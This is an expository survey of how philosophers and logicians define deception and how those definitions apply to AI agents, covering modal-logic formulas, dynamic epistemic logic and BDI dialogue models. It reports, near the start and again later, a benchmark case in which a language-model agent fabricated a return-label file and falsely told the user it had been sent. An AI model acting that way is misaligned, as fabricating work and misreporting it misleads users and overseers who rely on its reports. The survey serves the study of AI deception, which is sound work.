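# Formal definitions of deception in AI agents and how they are compared

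## What a definition of deception has to decide

Deception, in the ordinary sense, is causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers, logicians, biologists and computer scientists have tried to define it precisely enough to apply to an artificial agent, meaning a program that takes in information, chooses actions and communicates with people or other programs. Their definitions differ, so the same action by the same agent can count as deceptive under one and honest under another. Some require the agent to intend the false belief, while others depend only on the effect of what it says or does. Some require the attempt to succeed.

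*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on simulated everyday errands. In one errand, the agent had to return a cabinet to Amazon and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another made up a text file, named it after the broken attachment and sent it to the friend, then told the user that the printable label had gone out. *AgentDecept* counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome, regardless of the agent's intent, so by its definition the second agent deceived the user. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reserves the word "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. By that definition, the false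 report alone isn't enough to establish deceit.

Shkolnikov uses a thought experiment to show why intent might matter. A machine flips two coins. The first decides whether it announces that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second whether it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone who judges by outcomes alone has to call the machine deceitful in those cases, even though it doesn't choose that combination for its effect on anyone.

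Heather Roff, a policy analyst writing in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, pointed out that what a definition includes affects what seems to need regulation or a technical fix. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) observe in *ASSERT* that "deception" in audits of AI systems might mean asserting a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting one's capabilities. They fixed one definition and one scoring rubric, then gave the same 120 transcripts to different AI judges. At least one of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 36 transcripts, but both flagged only 10 of those. Each also ranked its own model as the most honest of the three systems under audit. Because the definition stayed the same, these results show how far judges can diverge in applying a definition they share. Disagreement about which definition to adopt is a separate source of variation.

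### The traditional formula

Much of the formal work starts from philosophy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition: to deceive is intentionally to cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson, another philosopher, has a slightly weaker version. Call the agent that may deceive the deceiver, the agent that may end up with the false belief the target, and the claim at issue φ. In Carson's version the deceiver deceives the target about φ if and only if

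- the deceiver intentionally causes the target to believe φ,
- φ is false, and
- the deceiver does not believe that φ is true.

Requiring deception to be intentional excludes cases that a broader definition would include. Under a dictionary definition, on which to deceive is simply to cause a false belief, a white object that looks red under a certain light can deceive. So can Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and unintentionally leaves him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. A minority of philosophers accept that Steffi deceived Paul. Many others say she only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional acts.

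The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false, while Carson's requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. He has deceived her under Carson's definition, but not under the traditional one, since he doesn't believe the bridge is dangerous.

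### Lying and deceiving

On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, and no one has to believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks his comrade is hiding with his cousins and tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. By chance the man is in the cemetery, so Ibbieta lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade was.

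People can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived John with a true statement, which philosophers call a palter. People can even deceive without saying anything, for instance by packing a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty.

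"Deceive" is a success verb, like "convince" but unlike "lie". Philosophers still argue over whether lying requires an intention to deceive, a dispute Don Fallis discusses in *Lying and Deception* (2010). The usual counterexample is a frightened witness who gives false testimony to stay alive but doesn't want anyone to believe it. A definition of deception doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the dispute is about lying.

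### The conditions

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) breaks lying and deception into named conditions, which serve as a standard for scoring logical formulas. The table shows the conditions for each side by side.

| Condition | What must hold | Lying | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The deceiver says or writes something | Yes | No |
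| Believe-false | The deceiver believes φ is false (weaker version: does not believe φ is true) | Yes | Yes |
| Addressee | The deceiver directs the act at the target | Yes | Disputed |
| Intent | The deceiver acts in order to make the target believe φ | Yes | Yes, with dissenters |
| Evidence | The target believes φ because of something the deceiver did or showed | No | Yes |
| Success | The target ends up with the false belief | No | Yes |

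Heidenreich keeps the addressee condition for deceiving, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy drops it. The encyclopedia's position is better. In its example, Mickey knows that the FBI is listening to his phone call and tells his friend Danny that "the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to send the listeners to the wrong place. Danny is the addressee, but the FBI agents are deceived. Artificial agents have eavesdroppers too. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers who train a model and the evaluators who test it among its possible audiences, alongside its users.

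Under the evidence condition, causing a false belief is deception only if the deceiver does so by producing evidence for it. If Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on Ben's brain, Mahon would not call it deception. If Andrew writes a book that purports to prove the vampires exist, and Ben reads and believes it, that is deception. Mahon also holds that merely getting Ben to read somebody else's vampire book is not deception, which is more debatable.

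Some AI researchers drop the success condition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) builds on a definition from psychology that treats deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not". This is convenient for a tester who has a model's output but no human target whose beliefs can be checked, and it also moves deception closer to lying.

Those who keep the condition still have to decide what counts as success. The target might acquire a new false belief, or keep an old one that she would otherwise have given up. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 paper much of this literature draws on, also count cases in which the target loses a true belief or never gets one, as when someone hides a page of the newspaper. Mahon objects that this is keeping a person in the dark rather than deceiving her. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga.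 Chisholm and Feehan also extend deception to omissions, such as not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus.

A definition also has to decide whether the target's belief must be false in fact or false according to what the deceiver believes. The traditional formula uses the first standard. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), uses the second, so a belief can qualify even if it is true. The belief that Ibbieta gave his interrogators would qualify.

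### Intention or function

The believe-false and intent conditions assume that the deceiver has beliefs and intentions. We can take this for granted with an estate agent, but a definition that covers programs has to specify what would count as a program having them.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic view of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The paper notes that this is difficult with language models because a change of context easily changes what they seem to believe, and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Under the test in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. The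 paper advises researchers to be careful with the word "deception" when an experiment cannot establish both.

Intending to deceive requires theory of mind, which is an agent's model of another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains why, using reasoning that goes back to developmental psychology. An agent that plans to deceive has the target's wrong belief as a sub-goal, which requires some grasp that others can be wrong. Roff wrote in IEEE Spectrum that either true AI deception has to wait for machines with a theory of mind, or intention is not a prerequisite and agents that have merely learned to hide resources or send false information already deceive.

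An intentional definition requires the deceiver to have beliefs and intentions, while a functional definition considers only what a signal does. Under Chen and colleagues' functional definition, a signal is deceptive, roughly, when it gives the target a belief that doesn't match the deceiver's own, the target acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the deceiver. The benefit condition is an addition to the traditional definition, which mentions neither gain nor harm. It may exclude kind deceptions, such as Roff's example of a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks.

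(The labels are not uniform. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, uses "functional" for a definition that makes deception an intentional process with an ulterior goal, and that definition belongs with the intentional ones.)

Shi and colleagues give an example that shows why it matters whether a definition requires intention. A language model falsely tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible continuation. It may have had the negative evidence, but its training had rewarded agreeing with users. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. An intentional definition would count at most the last of these as deception. Shi and colleagues can count all three because they define deception as output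 that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. They then separate "behavioural" deception, a side effect of training, from "strategic" deception in pursuit of an objective. Definitions that set intention aside can still disagree. Chen and colleagues also set it aside, but they treat a plain fabrication as hallucination unless the falsehood recurs, becomes more likely as its benefit grows, and influences the user.

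A tester can apply a functional definition without first settling whether a machine has a mind, but the definition has to exclude accidents and coin-flipping machines by some other means, if it excludes them at all. Intentional definitions exclude coin-flipping machines easily, but they require evidence about the inside of the system that outputs rarely supply. Which kind is better probably depends on its use. The person waiting for a return label has little reason to care why the report was false. An engineer who wants to prevent the next false report has good reason to, because Shi and colleagues argue that the remedy for side effects is better training signals and calibration, while the remedy for strategy is constraints on the model's objectives.

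### Six cases with one estate agent

Heidenreich illustrates the conditions with an estate agent who shows a customer round a flat. Five of the cases below come from that example. This report fills in a few of their details and adds the case of the garbled message. In the first three cases, the parquet floor is poor and the estate agent knows it.

1. The believed lie. He tells the customer that the parquet is of high quality, wanting her to believe it, and she does.
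2. The carpenter. He tells the same lie with the same aim, but this customer is a skilled carpenter, who looks at the floor and doesn't believe him.
3. The shining parquet. He remarks that the parquet shines brightly, which is true, so that she will infer high quality. She infers it.
4. The noisy neighbours. The last tenant left because of the noise next door. He knows this and keeps quiet about it so that she will go on assuming the flat is peaceful, and she does.
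5. The mistaken renovation. He tells her that the owner recently renovated the flat. He sincerely believes it, she believes him, and it is false.
6. The garbled message. He writes to her, truthfully, that the owner has not renovated the flat. A fault in transmission drops the word "not", and she believes what she reads.

The carpenter case differs from the believed lie only in that the lie fails. The shining parquet case succeeds like the believed lie, but without a false statement. In the noisy neighbours case, the estate agent says nothing about the noise. It is also hard to tell whether this case meets the evidence condition, because it is unclear what the agent has shown her.

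The last two cases are both innocent, but for different reasons. In the mistaken renovation, he acts in order to make her believe φ, and φ is false, but he doesn't believe it is false. In the garbled message, he believes φ is false, and she believes φ because of something he sent, but he didn't intend her to. A definition that relies on only the belief or only the intent to exclude accidents will therefore count one of these cases as deception. He may also profit from both mistakes, if she takes the flat, so requiring that the deceiver benefit would not reliably exclude them. A software agent could make a similar mistake by passing on, in good faith, the contents of a corrupted file or tool response, which is one of the six kinds of pressure that Zhang and colleagues apply.

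### Definitions, models and ways to compare them

A definition settles which acts count as deception. A model describes how an agent deceives: what it represents about the target, how it chooses what to say, and how the target responds. Sarkadi argues that the definition has to come first, because nobody can model a phenomenon without knowing what it is. But a good definition can be useless as a model. Sarkadi credits logical accounts with rigour but faults them for leaving out degrees of trust, bias and theory of mind, all of which affect whether a deception works. Conversely, a program built on a flawed definition can still mislead people very effectively.

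Researchers can compare this work in four ways. They can check which of the conditions each definition meets, as Heidenreich does. They can compare whole models by their properties, such as explainability or the ability to represent detection. They can apply several definitions to the same cases, such as the estate agent's, and look for opposite results. Or they can ask people whether an act was deceptive and see which definition matches their answers.

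## Deception defined in logics of belief and intention

Ordinary logic can express the claim that a parquet floor is of high quality, but not that an estate agent believes the claim or wants his customer to believe it. Modal logic can express these attitudes by adding operators that go in front of a sentence and can be stacked. Formal definitions of deception mostly use four of them. Below, i is the deceiver, j is the target, and p is the claim at issue.

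- Bᵢ p: i believes p.
- Iᵢ p: i intends to make p true.
- Cᵢⱼ p: i communicates p to j.
- Eᵢ p: i brings it about that p.

The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". If p is "the parquet is of high quality", then Iᵢ Bⱼ p means that the estate agent (i) intends the customer (j) to believe that the parquet is of high quality. Bᵢ ¬p means that the estate agent believes the claim is false, while ¬Bᵢ p means only that he doesn't believe it is true. The weaker condition also covers Michael, who had no idea whether his bridge was safe.

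The operators get their exact meaning from possible worlds. Bᵢ p is true if p holds in every world compatible with what i believes, and logicians usually treat intention and communication in the same way. Axioms fix how the operators interact. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014), agents never hold contradictory beliefs and are fully aware of their own beliefs, intentions and communications, so an agent who lies always believes that it is lying.

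### Lying and its relatives

Sakama and colleagues define lying as

Cᵢⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ p

The estate agent tells the customer that the parquet is high quality, but he believes it isn't and intends her to believe it is. The formula doesn't include the listener's reaction, so he also lies when he says this to the carpenter, who doesn't believe him.

A second version covers a case from Mahon. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and the agent doesn't suspect that he knows. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false because he is an informant himself, so the boss can only intend him to believe that the boss believes it. The last part of the formula therefore becomes Iᵢ Bⱼ Bᵢ p.

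For bullshit they follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom the mark of a bullshitter is indifference to the truth:

Cᵢⱼ p ∧ ¬Bᵢ p ∧ ¬Bᵢ ¬p

Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks without knowing whether that is a good idea. He doesn't care whether the client believes the advice, as long as he sounds like an expert. A salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about does want the customer to believe him, and they represent this intention by adding Iᵢ Bⱼ p.

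Withholding information concerns a truth q, such as the noise next door:

¬Cᵢⱼ q ∧ Bᵢ q ∧ Iᵢ ¬Bⱼ q

Under the 2014 formula, an estate agent withholds information if he believes that the neighbours are noisy, doesn't tell the customer, and intends her not to believe it. The formula that Heidenreich quotes from an earlier paper is stronger, since it requires him to intend that she believe the neighbours are not noisy. Suppose a robber demands to know where the valuables are and the householder keeps silent. The householder may not care what the robber ends up believing, as long as he doesn't find out where they are. In that case, the silence is withholding under the 2014 formula but not under the earlier one.

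The half-truth has the longest formula, because the deceiver has to predict an inference. Let m be the true remark that the parquet shines:

Cᵢⱼ m ∧ Bᵢ m ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ m ∧ ¬Bᵢ Bⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ Bⱼ (m → p) ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬p ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ p

He tells her that the parquet shines, believes it, and intends her to believe it. He doesn't think she already believes the parquet is good, but he thinks she believes that if it shines, it is good. He believes it is poor, doesn't tell her so, and intends her to believe it is good.

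Some relations between these notions follow from the axioms. An agent cannot both lie and bullshit with the same sentence. An agent that lies that p also withholds ¬p, and a half-truth always involves withholding. If an agent lies about one thing and sincerely reports another, it has lied about the two taken together. A long, mostly accurate report with one deliberate falsehood is therefore a lie when taken as a single claim.

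Sakama and colleagues also rank the four. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lying, whenever the preferred option would achieve its goal. Their reasons are partly moral and partly prudent, since the penalties for the preferred options are lower if the agent gets caught. The ranking depends on how far the speaker departs from what he believes. The customer may disagree with it, because the remark about the shine leaves her with the same false belief about the floor as the lie would have.

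### Formulas for deception

All the formulas so far can be true whatever the target ends up believing. Deception requires success as well, and the simplest way to include it is to add Bⱼ p. Barry O'Neill did this in 2003, in a paper that grew out of a talk at a conference on biblical economics:

Iᵢ Bⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Bⱼ p

The estate agent believes the parquet is poor but wants the customer to think it is good, and she does. If a friend told her the floor was good before the viewing and the agent never mentions it, the formula is still true even though he has done nothing, because it lacks the evidence condition.

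A group led by Babak Firozabadi had already used the "brings about" operator in 1998, in work on detecting fraud in trade procedures. One of their formulas is Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Eᵢ Bⱼ p. It gives the right result in the friend's case, because she, not the estate agent, brought the belief about. But the formula doesn't restrict the means, so Andrew's operation on Ben's brain counts as deception if Andrew thinks there are no vampires. It doesn't require intention either, so the garbled message also counts if one can bring something about by accident. In another of the group's versions, the agent only attempts to bring the belief about, so the estate agent deceives even the carpenter.

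Firozabadi and Andrew Jones added the means in 2001:

¬Bᵢ p ∧ Eᵢ Bⱼ Eᵢ m ∧ (((Eᵢ m ⇒ₛ O p) ∧ Bⱼ Eᵢ m) → Bⱼ p)

O p means that p ought to be the case, and ⇒ₛ means "counts as, within the institution s". For example, a university's issuing a card with someone's name on it counts as making that person a student. Suppose m is a signed renovation certificate. The estate agent doesn't believe that the owner renovated the flat, but he gets the customer to believe that he issued the certificate. If issuing one counts as a sign that the renovation ought to have happened, and she believes he issued it, then she believes that the owner renovated the flat.

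Heidenreich finds every condition here except intent, so the garbled message still counts as deception. The last part of the formula causes another problem. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the estate agent puts on a green tie, and green ties don't count as a sign of anything. He doesn't believe that the parquet is good, the customer sees the tie, and the conditional is true because its first half is false. Under the formula, he has therefore deceived her about the parquet by putting on the tie. Jones and Firozabadi presumably assumed that m counts as a sign of p, but the formula as Heidenreich prints it doesn't include this condition.

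The philosopher Georg Meggle had put the intention in a year earlier:

Iᵢ Bⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Cᵢⱼ m ∧ Bᵢ (Cᵢⱼ m → Bⱼ p) ∧ (Cᵢⱼ m → Bⱼ p)

The deceiver intends the target to believe p, believes that p is false, communicates m, and believes that communicating m will make the target believe p, and the target does come to believe p. Heidenreich objects that this definition requires a statement. A beginner can deceive a customer about his experience by dressing like a veteran estate agent, and a person can mislead a thief by packing a bag, both without speaking. The strength of the objection depends on what the communication operator C covers. Heidenreich takes it to cover speech and other utterances, while Sakama and colleagues let it cover any method of informing someone, linguistic or not. On the broader reading, wearing the suit might qualify as communication. Packing the bag is harder to include,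 because the owner is unlikely to describe himself as informing the thief of anything.

Meggle's formula also fails to exclude the case where the friend convinces the customer, which Heidenreich doesn't mention. An "if … then" sentence is true whenever its second half is true. Suppose the friend has already convinced the customer, and the estate agent remarks on the shine, believing this will convince her, but she isn't listening. Every part of the formula is true, even though his remark had no effect.

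Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalised the varieties of deception that Chisholm and Feehan described in 1977. They used a logic of action with one added operator, Fᵢ p, which means "i lets it remain the case that p". The deceiver either says something false or fails to say something true, and there are four possible effects on the target.

| Effect on the target | By saying p | By not saying ¬p |
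|---|---|---|
| Starts to believe p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Cᵢⱼ p → Eᵢ Bⱼ p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬p → Eᵢ Bⱼ p |
| Goes on believing p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Cᵢⱼ p → Fᵢ Bⱼ p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬p → Fᵢ Bⱼ p |
| Stops believing ¬p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Cᵢⱼ p → Eᵢ ¬Bⱼ ¬p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬p → Eᵢ ¬Bⱼ ¬p |
| Never comes to believe ¬p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Cᵢⱼ p → Fᵢ ¬Bⱼ ¬p | Bᵢ ¬p ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬p → Fᵢ ¬Bⱼ ¬p |

The arrow has to mean something like "and as a result". Each of the eight formulas can be written with or without the intention Iᵢ Bⱼ p. The noisy neighbours example fits the right-hand column of the second row, because the estate agent says nothing and the customer goes on believing that the flat is peaceful. The last two rows include cases where someone ends up with no opinion, which Mahon would describe as keeping that person in the dark.

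According to Heidenreich, the eight formulas fall short only in their treatment of evidence. This criticism seems harsh for the left-hand column, where the false statement itself could be the evidence, but it is fair for the right-hand column. In the shining parquet example, the estate agent never says that the parquet is good, so the left-hand column doesn't apply. He also never says that it is poor, and she comes to believe that it is good, so the case falls in the right-hand column, as deception by omission. That description leaves out his remark about the shine, which misled her.

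Sakama and Caminada draw the more general lesson that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, meaning that learning more can force someone to withdraw a conclusion. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so keeping a fact from the customer could only leave her with fewer conclusions. But she concludes that the flat is peaceful after seeing it, pleasant, on a calm afternoon, and she would drop that conclusion if she heard why the last tenant left, so keeping the reason from her leaves her with a wrong conclusion.

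None of these formulas requires p to be false in fact, so Ibbieta would have deceived his interrogators if they had believed him about the cemetery.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Heidenreich scored the modal formulas against the philosophers' conditions. Of the three formulas for lying, only the one by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, which first appeared in 2010, met all the conditions. None of the formulas for deception met them all. Heidenreich considers Jones and Firozabadi's formula, Meggle's formula and the eight forms the most suitable, because each lacks only one condition. O'Neill's formula also lacks only one by the same scoring, so it belongs on the list.

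The same three logicians had proposed a formula for deception in their 2010 paper defining lying. It failed the scoring because it doesn't require the deception to succeed. In a talk two years later, Sakama called it "half-truth" instead, a name Heidenreich thinks suits it better.

But the criteria are disputed, and which formulas count as adequate depends on them. The philosopher Jonathan Adler holds that deception need not be intentional. If he is right, the formula of Jones and Firozabadi meets every remaining condition, so Heidenreich treats its lack of intent as a minor problem. Carson denies that every lie involves an intention to deceive. If he is right, O'Neill's formula for lying, Cᵢⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p, is also adequate, since Heidenreich's only objection was that it implies the wrong intention, namely the crime boss's intention to be thought sincere. The literature on lying alone offers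 many other standards. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, formalised twelve definitions that Mahon had collected from philosophers.

The disputed addressee condition causes similar trouble. Heidenreich counts it as met if the formula mentions a target j, but Meggle's formula also requires the deceiver to communicate with j. So on a strict reading of C, Mickey hasn't deceived the FBI agents tapping his phone.

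Knowing which condition a formula fails to meet is more useful than knowing how many it meets, because readers can then tell what kind of case the formula will get wrong.

### Lies that change what people believe

These formulas all describe a single moment, whereas dynamic epistemic logic describes how an announcement changes beliefs. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (Hans van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as an action that changes one state of belief into another. To lie that p, the speaker must already believe ¬p. If the lie succeeds, the hearer believes p and the speaker still believes ¬p. If the speaker believes p, the announcement is truthful, even if p is false. If the speaker is uncertain about p, it is a bluff, which Sakama and colleagues call bullshit.

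The effect of an announcement depends on the hearer, and van Ditmarsch models three kinds. The first believes everything she is told, even if it contradicts her existing beliefs. The second accepts a statement only if it is consistent with her beliefs. The third always accepts it and revises her other beliefs to be consistent with it. The carpenter is the second kind. He can see that the floor is poor, so the estate agent's announcement does not change his beliefs.

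Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle to show what this adds. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and both know the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne opens with the lie "I know your number". Bill thinks she has 2 or 4, and she couldn't know his number with either, so he doesn't believe her. But Anne can't tell that the lie will fail, because as far as she knows, Bill could have 1. In that case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

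Now suppose that Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and that Bill replies with the lie "I know your number". Anne reasons that if he has 1, he would know from her remark that she doesn't have 0 and must have 2, whereas if he has 3, he couldn't know her number. She concludes that he has 1 and sincerely announces that she knows his number, but he actually has 3. Bill can now infer that she has 2, because with 4 she would have found his claim impossible. His claim has therefore become true. A static formula with a single Bᵢ ¬p cannot represent a claim that is a lie when the speaker makes it but becomes true after the listener replies.

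A lie can also succeed without making Bⱼ p true, where p is the lie's full content. Suppose it isn't raining in Seville, and I tell you, "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" If you believe me, you now think that it is raining, so the lie has worked. But you can't consistently believe everything I conveyed, which was that it is raining and that you don't know it.

The logic achieves this precision by leaving out intention, an omission van Ditmarsch acknowledges. In the related model of van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, the speaker need not be one of the agents the model describes, so the model does not represent the speaker's intentions. The frightened witness who doesn't want anyone to believe him therefore counts as a liar like any other. This logic also cannot describe the garbled message, because it assumes that every message arrives immediately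 and intact.

### Cause and influence

The trouble with the friend and the green tie came from using "if … then" where the definition needed "because". Sakama and colleagues sketch a repair with a causal arrow, ⇒, which can hold only if both sides are true. Deception by lying becomes

(Cᵢⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ p) ⇒ Bⱼ p

that is, i lies to j, and j believes p as a consequence. They define deception by bullshit, by withholding and by half-truth in the same way. The estate agent's tie no longer deceives anyone.

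Whether the definition also excludes the friend's case depends on what the arrow means. In their account, the arrow holds if the target believes p in every relevant world in which the deceiver lies. A customer whose friend has firmly convinced her of p would believe it in all of those worlds, but also in the worlds where the estate agent says nothing. To exclude her case, the arrow's truth conditions must also cover those other worlds.

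*A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama, 2017) develops a logic that links utterances, beliefs and the truth of what people say. It separates truthfulness, which depends on the speaker's belief, from "trustfulness", which depends on whether the statement is true. The estate agent who is mistaken about the renovation is truthful but not trustful, while Ibbieta is the reverse. In a causal logic of this kind, deception doesn't require intention. Intentional deception is one variety among others, such as indirect deception, in which a falsehood passes from one person to the next.

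*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) defines deception using an operator for when an agent "deliberately sees to it" that something happens. This means that the agent's choice guarantees the result whatever anyone else does, and that the result was not inevitable. An agent persuades someone of p if it knowingly sees to it, in this sense, that she will believe p at the next moment. It deceives her if it persuades her of p while believing that p will be false. An estate agent therefore can't deceive a customer into a belief that a friend has already made inevitable.

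They also model how the belief affects what the target does. John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a certain drug will end it without causing dependency. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. The paper calls John an optimist, meaning that he chooses an action if he believes its best possible outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of the alternatives. Once he believes the bot, he takes the drug because it is the only choice that looks good to him. His wife Ann then also influences what he does by removing the pills from the closet, which takes away an option rather than changing his mind.

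This definition of deception doesn't require harm, but its subtypes depend on whether the deceiver expects harm. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver believes the false belief will be bad for the target, benevolent if he believes it will be good for her, and reckless if he doesn't know which. Bonnet and colleagues use their assumptions about what the bot knows to prove that it deceives John malevolently.

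Those assumptions are strong, because the bot has to know in advance that John will believe it. Under this definition, an estate agent who lies and merely hopes to be believed has not deceived anyone, even if the customer believes every word, because he couldn't guarantee the result. Most deceivers are probably in his position. The definition is also too broad. It requires the deceiver to know that he is causing the false belief but doesn't require him to aim at it, so a false belief that he foresees as a side effect of an honest remark would count. It also doesn't restrict the means, so Andrew's brain surgery counts again.

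*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* defines manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal it, and its logic can also express deception. *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion* starts from a bare notion of misleading and distinguishes 81 variants of it. It proposes that a logical theory of misleading needs belief, desire, intention and causality, which is close to what the counterexamples above suggest.

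### Whether the operators apply to a trained system

One objection to these definitions is that nothing inside a trained neural network is labelled B (belief) or I (intention). Heidenreich had already complained that people who design agents don't usually work with such operators. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which goes on to propose its own definition, says that game theory and symbolic AI had supplied several definitions of deception but no overarching theory for agents that learn.

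The idealisations widen the gap. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, and whenever it communicates something it also communicates everything that follows from it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The logic also assumes that agents are always aware of their own beliefs, so a liar must believe that it is lying. That is hard to say of a language model if its apparent beliefs shift with the context.

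A defender can reply that the formulas specify what any implementation has to capture, not how the machinery works. For example, one agent sent its user's friend a made-up file in place of the return label, then reported that the label had gone out (p). The transcript establishes that the agent communicated p. For the report to be a lie, the agent must also have believed ¬p and intended the user to believe p. If it had no belief either way, the report was bullshit. A tester who has only the transcript has therefore established one of the three conditions for a lie, and knows that the belief and the intention still have to be established.

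Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* gives computational methods for lying, bullshitting and withholding information in logic programs. Heidenreich describes a simplified version in which an agent has a store of knowledge and a stock of disinformation. To get a conclusion accepted, the agent can leave out some of what it knows and add some disinformation. It is lying if it adds anything that its own knowledge contradicts, bullshitting if it adds only things that its knowledge leaves open, and withholding information if it only leaves things out.

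Anyone who can read the two stores can check which of these the program did, but only because a programmer wrote the agent's knowledge down as a list. A trained network has no such list, so a tester has to find a substitute for Bᵢ before applying the formulas to it. Programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions don't have this problem.

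## Dialogue agents that reason about the target's mind

Ștefan Sarkadi, Alison Panisson and their colleagues have modelled deceptive dialogue with BDI agents, which are programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Unlike the modal formulas, their models include the reasoning a deceiver uses to choose what to say and a target uses to decide what to believe.

### The ulterior goal

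Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first agent believes is false, "with the aim of achieving an ulterior goal or desire". The traditional formula doesn't include such a goal. The estate agent meets this extra condition because he lies about the parquet to get the customer to take the flat.

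This definition treats deception as an intention, so an attempt is enough, and the lie to the carpenter counts as deception. Sarkadi and colleagues define successful deception separately. It occurs when the target's final conclusion is one the deceiver wants her to reach but believes is false.

The ulterior goal requirement may not exclude anyone. In Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), the goal can be as simple as wanting the target to hold the false belief, so anyone who meets the intent condition already has one. On a stricter reading, the goal must go beyond that, and a person who fools a stranger just for the sake of it hasn't deceived him. Neither reading requires the deceiver to gain anything. A robot butler that answers "Very nice" to cheer up its owner has a further goal, even though the owner is the one who benefits.

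The goal matters more in the programs than in the definition because it gives the agent a reason to deceive. The agent can work backwards from the goal to a false belief that would help achieve it, and then to a statement that would produce that belief.

### Why deception needs a theory of mind and lying doesn't

That backward reasoning requires theory of mind, because the deceiver has to predict what the target will infer. In the short 2018 paper *Deception*, Sarkadi requires a mental model of the other agent for deceiving and for detecting deception, but not for lying. The handbook chapter adds that bullshitting does not require one either.

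In Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, lies and bullshit depend only on the speaker's own beliefs. A program could lie by looking up a proposition p in its list of beliefs and stating its negation, without any information about the listener.

A liar can do without representing the listener's beliefs only if the definition of lying leaves out the intent condition. Under the formula of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, a liar intends the listener to believe p, and so has to represent the listener's belief. But that liar only has to think the listener will believe what she is told, while the deceiver in these dialogue models also has to work out what she will conclude from it.

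Sarkadi and colleagues argue that a deceiver must have a model of the target. Without one, the target's false belief might result from some random action, which they would not call deception. This requirement excludes Shkolnikov's coin-flipping machine. It also excludes a sales program that has learned by trial and error that the phrase "one careful owner" sells cars, but has no representation of buyers. The program misleads buyers as reliably as a dealer could, but by this definition nobody has deceived them unless the people who run the program know what it is doing.

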